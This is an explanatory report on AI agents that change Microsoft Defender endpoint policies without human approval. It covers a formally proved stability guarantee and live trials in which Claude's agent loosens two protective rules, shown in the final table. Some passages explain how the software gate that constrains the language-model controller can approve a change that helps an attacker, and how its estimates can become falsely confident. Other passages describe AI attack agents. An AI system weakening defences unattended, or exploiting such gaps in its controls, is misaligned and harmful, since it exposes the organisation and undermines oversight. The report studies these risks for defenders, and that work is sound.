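# AI systems that change endpoint detection policies unattended in live environments: the risks and the evidence

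## Endpoint policies and what it means to change them automatically

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that runs on an organisation's laptops, servers and other machines, known as endpoints. It records what programs do on each machine, searches those records for signs of an attack, and can stop a program or cut a machine off from the network. Anton Chuvakin of the research firm Gartner coined a slightly longer version of the name in 2013.

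Customers control much of what an EDR does through the endpoint policy, the settings that decide what it records, reports, blocks or ignores on a group of machines. Administrators have to keep adjusting the policy, because a setting that stops intruders in one company can break the accounting software in another. Vendors now offer AI systems that make some of these adjustments in live environments without a person approving each one. A bad adjustment can let an intruder through or stop people from working. Such systems raise the questions of how likely either outcome is, whether an organisation can undo it, and how much a human approver would help.

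### From sensor to block

The EDR runs a sensor, a program with deep access to the operating system, on every protected machine. The sensor picks up events such as a program starting, writing a file, opening a network connection or requesting to read another program's memory. It sends many of these events to the vendor's cloud service, where they form the telemetry, the records that analysts search and detection software processes.

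Telemetry records only some of the events on an endpoint, and sometimes only a few. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, a study from the penetration-testing company Horizon3.ai, Prinos and Brush (2026) point out that Microsoft Defender reports events from one family of rules at most once an hour for each process. Anyone who counts those reports will undercount the blocks.

Rules determine how the system responds to events. Some run on the machine itself and block an action as a program attempts it. Others run in the cloud and compare events across machines and over time, because one event seldom proves much. For example, an administrator repairing a server and an intruder taking it over may type the same commands. When a rule matches, the system can alert an analyst, block the action, or contain a machine or account. In the leading products, the vendor's autonomous layer also decides on containment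 by itself, outside the rules the customer has set.

### What a policy contains

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) publishes a model policy that organisations can copy. It has a name, a platform (Windows 10 and later), a group of machines it applies to (all devices) and a list of rules, each with a mode and a line for exceptions. An administrator who edits one line changes the behaviour of every machine in the group.

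Microsoft Defender has 19 attack surface reduction (ASR) rules. Each can block one kind of behaviour common in attacks, such as a Word document launching another program. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* numbers the modes as 0 (off), 1 (block) and 2 (audit, which only logs the behaviour). Some rules also have a warn mode, which lets the user bypass the block for 24 hours.

Besides modes, policies can contain exclusions, which are instructions to ignore a file, folder, process or account. Their scope varies. In Defender, an administrator can exclude a program from all ASR rules or from a single one, and several ASR rules ignore the customer's antivirus exclusions. An alert suppression leaves the rule running but makes the console hide or close alerts that match a given description, so that analysts do not have to read them.

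Automation settings limit what the vendor's autonomous layer may do. Prinos and Brush report that Defender's customers can choose an automation level and exempt particular accounts, but cannot inspect the reasoning behind an individual containment. The default level is full automation.

### One rule in its three modes

The ASR rule against credential theft shows what the modes do in practice. Windows checks passwords through a process called the Local Security Authority Subsystem Service (LSASS), which keeps users' credentials in memory after they sign in. An intruder with sufficient rights on one laptop can use a tool such as Mimikatz to copy passwords, or scrambled forms of them, from that memory and try them on other machines.

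Before a Windows program can read another program's memory, it must call OpenProcess() and specify the access rights it needs. If an untrusted process requests the right to read the memory of LSASS during this call, the rule denies that right but lets the process keep running.

| State of the rule | An intruder's tool requests LSASS memory | What the rule records |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The rule does nothing | Nothing |
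| Log-only | The rule lets the request through | An event noting what it would have blocked |
| Block | The rule refuses the request | An event noting the block |
| Block, with the tool's path excluded | The rule does nothing | Nothing |

For the exclusions in the last row, ASR rules neither block nor log the excluded file, according to Microsoft's FAQ. An exclusion is therefore the same as switching the rule off for that program, and it removes more than log-only mode, which still leaves a record. If an intruder can place a tool at the excluded path, the rule won't block or log that tool either.

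Log-only mode, the cautious first step for most rules, is close to useless for this one because so many harmless programs request access to LSASS memory without needing it. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules deployment overview* gives the example of Chrome's updater, which fails to read LSASS when the rule is in block mode. The log fills with events, but Chrome still updates. Microsoft therefore tells customers that they may skip log-only mode for this rule and go straight to block mode, starting with a small set of machines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists it among three ASR rules that organisations can typically adopt with little effect on their business.

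Even so, the rule is off by default. TechRadar's *Microsoft is hoping to make it tougher to steal Windows passwords* reported Microsoft's 2022 announcement that block would become the default, but Microsoft's reference page still lists the default as not configured. A machine with the rule off may still be protected, because Windows has a separate feature, LSA protection, that does much the same job. Where LSA protection is active, Microsoft classes the ASR rule as not applicable. A policy that lists the rule as "off" can thus describe either an exposed machine or one that another control already covers. Judging a policy change therefore requires looking beyond the changed line to the defensive posture, which is how well all the controls in force would together prevent, detect and contain an attack.

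### Policy changes, content updates and responses

Three kinds of automatic action on an endpoint are easy to confuse: content updates, responses and policy changes. A content update comes from the vendor and changes what the product recognises. Microsoft continually refines Defender's threat definitions and replaces its detection engine every month, without altering the modes a customer has chosen. A response deals with one incident. Darktrace, a security vendor, describes one that blocks all outgoing connections from a compromised device for an hour, giving the customer's staff time to investigate. The device then returns to its previous state.

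A policy change covers a whole group of machines and lasts until somebody reverses it. It also alters the evidence available afterwards. *LSASS Access Detected via Attack Surface Reduction* (Neis, 2018) is a detection that security teams can load into their own monitoring systems. It searches the Defender log for event number 1121 on LSASS and lists the credential-theft rule as a requirement. According to RuleHound's catalogue entry of the same name, that event marks a block. An administrator who moves the rule from block to log-only therefore disables the detection as well, perhaps without knowing that a colleague relies on it. The search still runs but returns nothing, just as it would in a week without attacks. The next person or tuning agent (an AI system that chooses and applies policy changes) to make a tuning decision then has less evidence to work from.

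The line between a policy change and a vendor update or incident response is not always clear. One ASR rule blocks programs that are too new or too rare to have a reputation, using criteria that Microsoft's cloud service maintains. The rule may start blocking an application after an update even though the customer has changed nothing. Microsoft suggests adding an exclusion, so a reputation check on the vendor's side can lead to a lasting change in the customer's policy. Some responses also outlast the incident. Prinos and Brush found that they could release isolated machines programmatically but had to release contained user accounts by hand in Microsoft's portal, and a containment that nobody remembers to lift has the same effect as a lasting policy.

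### Missed attacks and blocked work

A policy change can do harm by letting an attack through, hiding an attack, or blocking legitimate work. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot attack surface reduction rules* uses the standard terms "false negative" for a failure to block what the rule should block and "false positive" for a block on something harmless.

Even the credential-theft rule, which has a reputation for causing little trouble, produces false positives. Patch My PC, which makes application-updating software, says that it often encounters the rule in customers' environments and that the rule can interfere with its tool. Microsoft lists a password-synchronisation product from Quest as incompatible. The rule shows no pop-up when it blocks something, so the people affected may know only that a tool has stopped working, but they notice immediately and know whom to contact.

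No one reports a missed attack when it happens. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. The median for espionage cases was 122 days. In 48% of all the investigations, the first evidence came from outside the organisation. By the time an intrusion is discovered, an exclusion that somebody added weeks earlier is one of many possible causes. Security teams also cannot count on the product to have recorded the attack. Prinos and Brush cite a test of eleven commercial EDR products in which most neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

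Wrongful blocks generate more feedback than missed attacks, which pushes tuning towards looser settings. A wrongful block produces a complaint and a request for an exclusion, and Microsoft's troubleshooting guide lists exclusions as the remedy. The guide has no matching adjustment for a missed attack; the customer checks the prerequisites, tests the rule in log-only mode and sends logs to support. CIAOPS's *Making Attack Surface Reduction Rules Actually Work in Microsoft 365*, a practitioner's guide, describes firms that leave their rules in log-only mode permanently because "it caused issues once", but this is one consultant's impression, without figures on how common the habit is. A serious breach pushes towards stricter settings, but breaches are rarer than complaints and come to light later. Automated tuning is subject to the same bias. An agent that works from alert volumes and help-desk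 tickets receives plenty of evidence about blocked work and almost none about missed attacks, unless someone supplies it, for instance by staging attacks.

### Why policies need tuning at all

Choosing good settings once and leaving them is hard, partly because there are so many. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has more than 100 baseline settings. Prinos and Brush calculate that even if each could only be on or off, there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations, before counting exclusions or differences between machines. No single configuration is best for every business, because the best one depends on which programs the business runs.

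False alarms are another reason. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres in which analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% belonged to real attacks. The alerts came from network monitoring, so the figures do not carry over directly to endpoints, but there is the same pressure to suppress false alarms and the same danger of suppressing alerts from real attacks.

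Microsoft recommends introducing ASR rules gradually. A customer should run a new rule in log-only mode for about 30 days, add exclusions for the business applications it would have blocked, and only then switch it to block. Large organisations should do this in successively larger groups of machines, called rings. Microsoft also recommends that customers start blocking with the rule that has triggered the fewest events, and get feedback from the test users in the first ring before going further.

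Prinos and Brush say the 30 days apply to every policy. Microsoft's own documentation exempts the three standard rules, including the one against credential theft, although Microsoft urges extensive testing of another of the three at firms that use its Configuration Manager. The other 16 ASR rules each need the full 30 days, which would take well over a year if they were done one after another.

In practice, an organisation that follows the advice can tighten only a few settings in each cycle without risking disruption, but it can loosen one in an afternoon. Prinos and Brush built this imbalance into the cost model for their trials of tuning agents.

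### Degrees of autonomy

An AI system can take over this work to different extents. At the lowest level, it only recommends changes. For example, it might report that a rule has logged no legitimate program for a month and suggest switching the rule to block mode, and an administrator then decides whether to do so. At the next level, the system prepares the change and applies it once a person approves. A system with more autonomy announces the change and applies it after a fixed interval unless someone objects. At the highest level, the system makes the change without waiting, and people learn of it from a log or a notification.

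A change is unattended if it takes effect in the live system without a person approving that particular change. This includes changes that a system makes and then reports. It also includes changes that a system makes unless an administrator vetoes them, because silence may mean that the administrator agreed or that they did not see the message in time. A change is still unattended if somebody once approved the system as a whole, or a list of changes from which it may choose, though such approval may considerably affect the risk. An organisation can also mix degrees of automation, for example by letting a system tighten rules unattended while a person approves every exclusion.

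Darktrace describes a case in which requiring human approval may have let an attack continue. A customer had the company's response product in "human confirmation mode" when a device on its network downloaded malware of the kind used to flood websites with traffic. Darktrace says that autonomous mode would have cut the device's outgoing connections at the first suspicious download and prevented everything that followed. This is a vendor's claim about what would have happened, and it concerns an hour-long response rather than a policy change, but the argument for removing human approval usually takes this form.

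### The argument from attackers' speed

The figures behind that argument have fallen sharply. Security companies measure "breakout time", the time between an intruder first gaining a foothold and moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026), in its annual threat report, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average in its 2018 report was just under two hours.

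*AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the company was abandoning breakout time as a measure by autumn 2026. AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person at a keyboard. In a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a control blocked it, and 17 minutes later it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports a similar finding from Microsoft's annual report, that AI has cut the time for finding credentials and moving between machines from days to minutes, though the methods are familiar.

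Defenders who wait for people to act are slow by comparison. In September 2026 attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit that warns organisations about security flaws. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that an AI agent gained full control of a server within seconds. According to Columbus, DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine to contain it. Its responders are volunteers who had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift should respond faster.

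The median time Mandiant measured for one criminal group to hand a compromised network to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, but such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of that year's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Most of the figures on attack speed also come from companies that sell automated defences. Still, the trend towards faster attacks is hardly in doubt, because several of these companies report it from separate caseloads and a victim has published its own timings.

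The figures support automatic responses more clearly than automatic policy changes, because nearly all of them concern the minutes after a break-in. An automatic response can contain an account before anyone investigates, whereas a policy is meant to be in place before the break-in. If the rule against credential theft is off when the intruder arrives, editing the policy will help only if the change reaches the machines within minutes.

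For policy changes, the relevant race is longer, running from the publication of a new attack method to the day the defender's settings account for it. The gap between attackers and defenders is wide here too. CrowdStrike (2026) found in its August threat-hunting report that Chinese state-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of the release of working attack code. Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, says that a new detection rule in the British public sector takes weeks to go live and has to pass a change board. This is a practitioner's opinion, but 30 days of log-only testing would cause a similar delay even without a board.

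The case for changing a policy quickly is much stronger for tightening than for loosening. An exclusion for a broken application can usually wait for a person to approve it, though some work is lost in the meantime and a hospital might not be able to wait. Removing the approver also removes only part of the delay. Approval can take minutes, or weeks where a board has to meet, and an AI system can do without it. But the 30 days in log-only mode are for collecting evidence about which programs a rule would break, including those that run only at the end of the month. A tuning agent that skips this period has no more evidence about the next payroll run than the administrator had.

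## The mathematical guarantee that no change weakens the defence

A tuning agent with little evidence about the effects of a change could still be safe if someone had already proved that no change available to it can weaken the defence. *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, May 2026) offers a proof that comes close to this. It appeared a month before Prinos and Brush's study of tuning agents, and its eight authors include Snehal Antani, the chief executive of Horizon3. In the system it describes, a large language model chooses endpoint policies, while conventional software does the calculations and limits which policies the model can choose. The paper's theorem describes how the combined system behaves, whichever model is used.

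Horizon3 (2026) said in a press release that the result makes "safe, automatic tuning" possible in live environments. A computer has checked the theorem, so its correctness is not in doubt. What a customer can conclude from it depends on how well its quantities match the customer's network and which kinds of harm they measure.

### The attacker's best route

An attack graph is a map of the ways an intruder could move through a network. Its nodes are positions such as control of a laptop or possession of an administrator's password. Its edges are the steps between positions, and each step has a probability of success that depends on the controls in force, including endpoint policies. For example, switching the credential-theft rule to block mode lowers the probability that an intruder who can run a program on the laptop will get the administrator's password.

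In a constructed example, an intruder has three routes to the server that manages a company's accounts. Route A starts with stealing a password from a computer's memory, which succeeds with probability 0.1 while the credential-theft rule is in block mode, and continues with a step that succeeds with probability 0.8. If the steps are independent, the route succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Route B is a single step that succeeds with probability 0.1. Route C starts with the same theft as Route A, but its second step faces a stronger control and succeeds with probability 0.2, so the route succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

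The defender does not know which route an intruder will take, so Prinos and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to a policy. The attacker sees it and replies with the route that has the highest expected payoff, known as the best response. The game value S is that expected payoff. If reaching the server is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, the best response in the example is route B, and S is 0.10.

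Few real intruders know the policy that well, so S is a cautious measure. The caution is justified because, according to *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), a defender who assumes the attacker will follow a rule of thumb rather than the best available strategy can end up much worse off.

Games of this kind can also be solved, at least approximately, on large networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) covers a related game on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The defender places honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder) to minimise the attacker's chance of taking over the whole system. Finding the best placement is computationally hard, but the solver produced near-optimal plans for graphs of about 100,000 nodes and a million edges.

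### How the software limits the language model

The language model in *Stable Agentic Control* calls tools to calculate S. These are ordinary programs that always return the same output for the same input. One finds the attacker's best response, others manipulate the attack graph, and another updates the system's estimates from new telemetry. The model reads the results and picks an action from a catalogue. Software enforces the catalogue as the model's choice leaves the tools, so a setting the model invents cannot reach a machine.

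Prinos and Brush adapted this architecture for their June study. Their agent chooses from a catalogue of 26 Microsoft Defender policies, 19 of them ASR rules, each with up to three modes. The catalogue contains no exclusions, so the agent cannot weaken the defence by exempting a single program from a rule. But if a rule breaks an application, the agent can only fix the problem by loosening the whole rule.

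A catalogue rules out unapproved changes, but an approved change can still be harmful. For example, the June catalogue allows moving a rule from block to off, which would be a bad choice on most days. The June system therefore also has a gate, a fixed program that checks before deployment that the proposed changes fit a cost budget, all come from the catalogue and do not increase game value. If a proposal fails, the program deploys the next-best option that passes, or nothing.

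Control engineers call the tool that updates the estimates an observer. It starts with an estimate of something it cannot measure directly, such as how often password theft succeeds, and combines this with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the two are equally uncertain, the new estimate lies halfway between them and has half the variance. Every further measurement reduces the variance again. Prinos and Brush set the measurement noise low in their trials, at 0.05, because they trusted their penetration tests to show directly what an attacker could do.

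### A single number that should fall

The proof combines the two concerns, the attacker's prospects and the defender's ignorance, in one quantity:

V = S + λθ

S is the game value, θ is the defender's remaining uncertainty, and λ is the weight given to that uncertainty. Prinos and Brush used λ = 1.0, which weights S and θ equally. They label θ "defender confidence", but since V is supposed to fall as the defence improves, θ has to measure the confidence the defender still lacks.

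V is a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system will settle, without having to work out every path it might take. The usual example is a marble rolling in a bowl. Friction keeps reducing the marble's energy, which cannot drop below its value at the bottom, so the marble comes to rest there whatever route it takes. If every round of policy changes reduces V in the same way, the system will settle whichever sequence of changes the language model tries.

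Including θ gives the agent a reason to turn on logging. Moving a rule from off to log-only leaves S unchanged, but the new records reduce uncertainty, so V falls. The drawback is that V can also fall when S rises, because a large enough drop in θ outweighs the increase. For example, if a change raises S from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers θ from 0.30 to 0.20, then with λ = 1, V falls from 0.40 to 0.32 even though the attacker's best route has improved. This is a good reason for the June gate to check game value separately.

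### What the proof certifies

Prinos and colleagues wrote their proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", but this proof has no such gaps. A complete Lean proof establishes that the conclusions follow from the stated definitions and assumptions. Lean cannot check whether those definitions describe a particular company's network.

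The theorem certifies three properties. Controllability means the available changes are enough to steer the system where it should go. Observability means the sensor data are enough to work out the system's state, despite uneven sensor coverage. Input-to-state stability concerns how the system responds to disturbances, and it distinguishes operation with an adversary from operation without one.

S already contains an imagined attacker who plays the best response, so "without an adversary" refers to a different one, who pushes V upwards during the tuning, for instance by stealing a password that opens a new route. V falls towards its minimum and stays there if there is no such disturbance; otherwise it stays below a ceiling that rises with the strength of the disturbance.

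Keeping V below a ceiling is a much weaker guarantee than steady improvement. In a simple example, each round of tuning halves V and the adversary then adds 0.05. If V starts at 0.40, it falls to 0.25, then 0.175, and approaches 0.10. If it starts at 0.02, it rises to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, and approaches 0.10 from below. Both sequences satisfy input-to-state stability, even though the defender's position gets worse in every round of the second.

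A customer cannot easily tell which of the two promises applies on a given day, because intruders often go unnoticed for weeks while their victims believe they are operating normally. The ceiling still has some value, since it rules out an adversary leading the agent to dismantle the defence step by step without limit. How reassuring it is depends on its height, since capping the attacker's chance of success at 10% is useful but capping it at 90% is not.

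Two corollaries extend the certificate to any controller and any adversary that choose from the catalogues. The corollary about controllers is the stronger selling point, because it lets a customer replace the language model with a weaker or even malfunctioning one without losing the guarantee. Since the guarantee cannot depend on the controller's good judgement, the catalogue and the tools must exclude dangerous choices, and a customer would need to inspect them.

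The corollary about adversaries has a limit that matters more in practice, because it assumes that the adversary also chooses from a catalogue. It covers an intruder who combines known steps in a new order, but not one who exploits a flaw missing from the catalogue or enters through a machine missing from the graph.

### Results on real attack graphs

Prinos and colleagues checked their claims on 282 attack graphs of real enterprises and found that the claims held with margin. Horizon3 says that the tests covered 161 organisations in 25 industries and drew on data from 250,000 penetration tests. This is far better than testing on invented networks, because real ones contain the forgotten accounts and odd permissions that attackers use. However, the tests still only checked calculations, because the model's probabilities determine the effect of a policy change on a graph.

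The paper's main performance figure is from a test on paired telemetry, which records the same attacks from both the attacker's and the defender's sides. Game value ended 59% lower with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller than with a deterministic greedy baseline. A greedy program takes whichever option brings the largest immediate gain, which can work badly when the attacker always has a choice of routes. If two routes each succeed with probability 0.5, closing either one leaves S at 0.5 because the attacker uses the other. The greedy program finds no immediate gain in closing either route and may stop, whereas a program that plans further ahead closes both.

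The 59% reduction in S is relative to the greedy program's result, not the network's original state. If the greedy program left S at 0.50, Claude Sonnet 4 would have brought it to about 0.21. This would mean 59% fewer break-ins only if the graph were right about how often each step succeeds and real intruders attacked as the game assumes.

Prinos and colleagues repeated the run 40 times at four temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a language model's output. The final game value was the same every time, although according to Horizon3 the model took different sequences of actions. This is good evidence that the model's randomness, a real concern with language models, does not affect the outcome. It is not evidence about variation between customers, because 40 runs on different networks would be very unlikely to produce identical values.

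In another 40 runs, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the catalogue but settled on worse game values. Prinos and colleagues conclude from this that stability does not depend on the controller's ability. That is fair, but the result also shows that the quality of the defence does. Horizon3 summarises the finding as "safety is independent of model capability", which is true only if safety means staying within the approved catalogue. A stable system can still settle on a weaker policy than necessary, which leaves the customer more exposed.

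Horizon3 also reports that the models proposed nothing outside the catalogue in more than 420 deployments, although this does not rule out a low failure rate. Under adversarial pressure, the system improved its observability 4.7-fold by adjusting logging policies. Tuning took about three rounds on average, and the first round often produced 97.7% of the total improvement.

If tuning lowers S by 0.40 in all, everything after the first round contributes about 0.009. Nobody knows the success probability of a password theft to within 0.009, so an agent can keep making changes that lower S in the model but may weaken the real defence. The case for letting an agent act unattended is therefore better for the first round of tightening than for the small adjustments that follow.

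### The proof and the press release

Horizon3 claims more in its press release than the theorem proves. It says that every policy change on the real graphs made the defender's position strictly better, "with no risk of regression", and that the proofs show a system that "always gets stronger with every policy change". It concludes that its NodeZero platform can adjust Microsoft Defender policies with the assurance that changes "will not degrade the overall defensive posture".

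The claim about the graphs may well be accurate for the tests, but it is weak evidence about a customer's defensive posture. The theorem guarantees steady improvement only when there is no adversary, and otherwise guarantees only a bound. Horizon3 draws this distinction in a companion post, *Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production*, which describes a posture that improves in normal operation "while remaining bounded under adversarial pressure". The post is the better guide for a security team deciding whether to let the agent work unattended. The press release also describes the system as remaining stable "even when attackers try new tactics", but this holds only for new selections from the attack catalogue.

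It is also unclear what customers could buy. In May, Horizon3 wrote that NodeZero "can now autonomously adjust EDR policies". When Horizon3 (2026) announced a $250 million funding round in August, it said it would use the money to develop products including "new autonomous blue-team agents" (defensive agents) that fix the problems found by penetration tests. On 12 November, according to its *Press Releases* page, it launched a laboratory to research closed-loop systems that are safe in production. These statements are compatible if the May feature is narrow and the later agents are meant to do more. But Horizon3 is less able to promise that such loops carry no risk while it is still researching how to make them safe in production.

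### A change that passes the check and helps the attacker

The three-route example shows that a change can be harmful even when the proof is correct. Suppose the second control on route C interferes with a backup program, and the agent proposes to loosen it so that 90% of attempts get past it instead of 20%. In the model, an attack on route C now succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Route B is still the attacker's best route at 0.10, so S does not change and a "no worse" gate lets the proposal through.

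Suppose the credential-theft rule works less well than modelled, and password theft succeeds with probability 0.51 instead of 0.1. Routes A and C both start with that theft, so the error affects both.

| Route | Model, before | Model, after | Reality, before | Reality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.102 | 0.459 |
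| Attacker's best | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.408 | 0.459 |

The true best route has changed from A to C, and the attacker's chance of success has risen from 0.408 to 0.459. The gate worked as designed. It compared two numbers from the model, and both were 0.10.

Requiring a strict improvement would stop this proposal but would not solve the problem. The agent could loosen C and slightly tighten B, from 0.10 to 0.095. S would then fall to 0.095, a strict improvement in the model, but the true figure would still rise to 0.459.

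A smaller error than the one in the table would also make the gate's verdict wrong, though it would do less damage. Loosening C helps the attacker once password theft succeeds more than about 11% of the time, because 0.9 times anything above 0.111 exceeds route B's 0.10. The model's figure of 10% is just below that threshold.

Such errors are likely, and some of the best evidence comes from Horizon3. Horizon3 (2025) analysed more than 7,000 attempts by NodeZero to install a remote-access tool on customers' machines. In most cases NodeZero got past the EDR by reusing stolen credentials, and the company described the behavioural triggers of EDR products as "often inconsistent". Gates (2025), in *Endpoint Security Effectiveness*, describes a large transport organisation whose leaders thought their EDR deployment was strong until a test found machines with no EDR sensor. Horizon3 was selling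 a testing product on both occasions, so it had reason to stress the gaps. Still, its argument that assumed protection differs from proven protection also applies to the assumed probabilities in an attack graph.

Prinos and Brush cite independent support from a 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues, which compared the detection rules of three products with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The rules covered between 48% and 55% of the techniques, and two products that covered the same technique did not necessarily catch the same attacks. This matters because the June system links policies to attack steps by looking for shared ATT&CK techniques. A shared technique shows that a rule is relevant to a step, but it is weak evidence of how often the rule will stop that step.

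Horizon3's graphs come from real penetration tests, so their probabilities have a strong basis for the network as it stands. A test that steals a password proves that the route exists. But a gate has to compare the present network with the network after the change, which does not exist yet, so it must predict how well each control will work in its new mode. Prinos and Brush recommend adjusting expected effectiveness based on observation, which would be unnecessary if the expectations were reliable.

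Testing again after each change, as the June system does, should reveal a bad prediction within a round, though the network stays exposed until then. Retesting also depends on measurements that are right on average. An observer might start with an estimate of 0.50 for password theft, close to the true 0.51, and then receive three measurements of 0.10 because the log counts blocks of harmless programs as blocks of the attacker. If the initial estimate was as uncertain as a single measurement, the new estimate is the average of the four numbers, 0.20, with a quarter of the original variance. The estimated game value, the uncertainty and V all fall, although the network has not changed and the system is now confident in a false estimate. This mistake is easy to make with the password-theft rule, which fired mainly on harmless Windows processes in the June trials.

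### Harms that game value leaves out

Even with perfect probabilities, S would measure only what the attacker gains. A policy that blocked every program on every machine would bring S close to zero, but nobody could work. Tightening a single ASR rule can also reduce S while stopping the payroll run. Such a change would still count as an improvement under the theorem because it lowers S.

Prinos and Brush limit disruption indirectly in the June system, through the cost budget. Moving a rule from log-only to block uses 0.20 of the 0.66 available in each round, to reflect the testing that Microsoft recommends. This slows the agent down but doesn't steer it away from the rules that would do the most damage, because the move uses the same amount whether the rule breaks the payroll program or breaks nothing.

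Delay and detection are harder to model. In the three-route example, an attack that takes a month is worth as much to the intruder as one that takes a minute, so a control that only slows intruders down has no effect on S. A payoff that falls with time can avoid this. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, reaching the target at time T is worth e^(−λT), where λ is a discount rate unrelated to the λ in V. At a rate of 0.1 an hour, success after five hours is worth 0.61 and success after ten hours is worth 0.37.

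Suppressing an alert can leave both parts of V unchanged. S stays the same, and so does θ if the agent still reads the underlying events. But analysts no longer see the alerts, so an intruder who gets past the rule by another method may remain in the network for longer. A customer would almost certainly regard that as a weaker defence, but a proof about V would not account for it.

A system could check for some of these harms separately. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, the defender balances security against usability because extreme settings heavily penalise legitimate users. According to Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules overview*, Defender's vulnerability-management tool estimates the percentage of an organisation's devices that could accept an ASR rule in block mode without adverse effects. A gate could reject any tightening for which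 that percentage is too low. Somebody would still have to set the threshold, which would differ between a hospital's medication system and its reception desk.

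## Trials of tuning agents on live defences

The gate's predictions about a commercial EDR need testing on the product itself, but researchers had tested most AI defenders only in simulations. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of defending a simulated network. Defenders lost points whenever an attacker damaged a service or ordinary users could not reach one. Software trained specifically for that simulation scored better than the language models did. But programmers cannot reproduce the vendor's autonomous layer in a product such as Defender without knowing how that layer makes decisions.

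Prinos and Brush instead let two tuning agents change the settings of a working Defender installation and attacked it 20 times over nine days in May 2026. They call their system the first evaluation framework for agents that tune a commercial EDR and present the results as a demonstration of the method, not a ranking of the agents. The results still show how the kind of agent Horizon3 had promoted that month behaved on the real product.

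### The laboratory and its attacker

The laboratory was a version of Game of Active Directory, a practice network for penetration testers, with eight machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three were domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts, and the others were three ordinary servers, a workstation and a Linux machine. The accounts belonged to two organisations linked by a trust relationship, so an intruder had to steal credentials and cross from one to the other to take over the whole network.

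Horizon3's NodeZero carried out the attacks. It chains attack steps together without human direction, and a complete attack took between one and two hours. After each attack, software matched NodeZero's record of its actions against the activity Defender had recorded. The agent received the combined record with a list of candidate policies and chose its next changes. The software deployed them without anyone approving the individual changes, waited for the machines to restart and launched another attack.

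One agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, and the other used Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a much smaller model specialised in security. Prinos and Brush ran four pairs of trials, with one trial per model in each pair. Each pair began with one baseline attack on the lab with no policies deployed, and both models then tuned the defence separately from that starting point. Each model completed eight rounds over its four trials, making 20 attacks in total with the four baselines.

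The lab differed from a customer's network in two important ways. Prinos and Brush switched off Defender's cloud-delivered protection, because Microsoft can change it at any time and a change would have skewed the comparison. The lab also had no employees at work, and its machines ran Windows and its background services but no business software, such as a payroll program, that a rule could break. The trials therefore could not show whether the agents' choices would have disrupted a business.

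### The price of tightening and loosening

Within the budget of 0.66 per round, tightening a rule cost far more than loosening one.

| Change | Cost | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Off to block | 0.33 | Enforcement without earlier testing |
| Log-only to block | 0.20 | 30 days of logging and a review of false positives |
| Block to log-only | 0.04 | Return to logging |
| Block to off | 0.02 | Emergency shutdown of a rule |
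| Off to log-only | 0.02 | Trivial |
| Log-only to off | 0.02 | Trivial |

An agent could therefore switch two rules straight from off to block in one round, or move three from log-only to block. Taking a rule through log-only mode counts as 0.22 in total, a third less than switching it straight to block. That route takes a month in a company, but in the lab it took one extra round of a few hours. The lab also had no users, so the log could not contain user complaints.

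The budget would let an agent switch off the entire defence in a single round. Each move from block to off uses 0.02 of the 0.66 budget, which allows 33 moves, and the catalogue has only 26 policies. The gate's catalogue check would not stop this, because "off" is an approved setting. Only the gate's third check, that game value must not rise, prevents it. If neither the proposal nor any substitute passes, the trial ends.

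### How Claude's agent came to loosen two rules

The agents used three of the 26 policies. Two were ASR rules, one against credential theft and the other against programs started through PsExec and WMI, administrative tools that intruders use to run commands on other machines. The third was LSA protection, a Windows feature that, like the first rule, guards credentials in memory.

In the first round of all four of its trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its whole budget on the credential-theft rule and LSA protection. Microsoft calls the rule "redundant" alongside LSA protection, so half of that budget went to duplicate protection. The model left the remote-command rule until a later round and, in Pair 3, never selected it.

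Prinos and Brush report that six of the eight trials converged on the same three controls. Only five of them ended with all three in block mode. The sixth is Claude's trial in Pair 1, which went as follows:

| Round | Changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential-theft rule to block, LSA protection to block | 0.66 |
| 2 | Remote-command rule to block | 0.33 |
| 3 | Credential-theft rule to log-only, remote-command rule to log-only, LSA protection to block | 0.41 |

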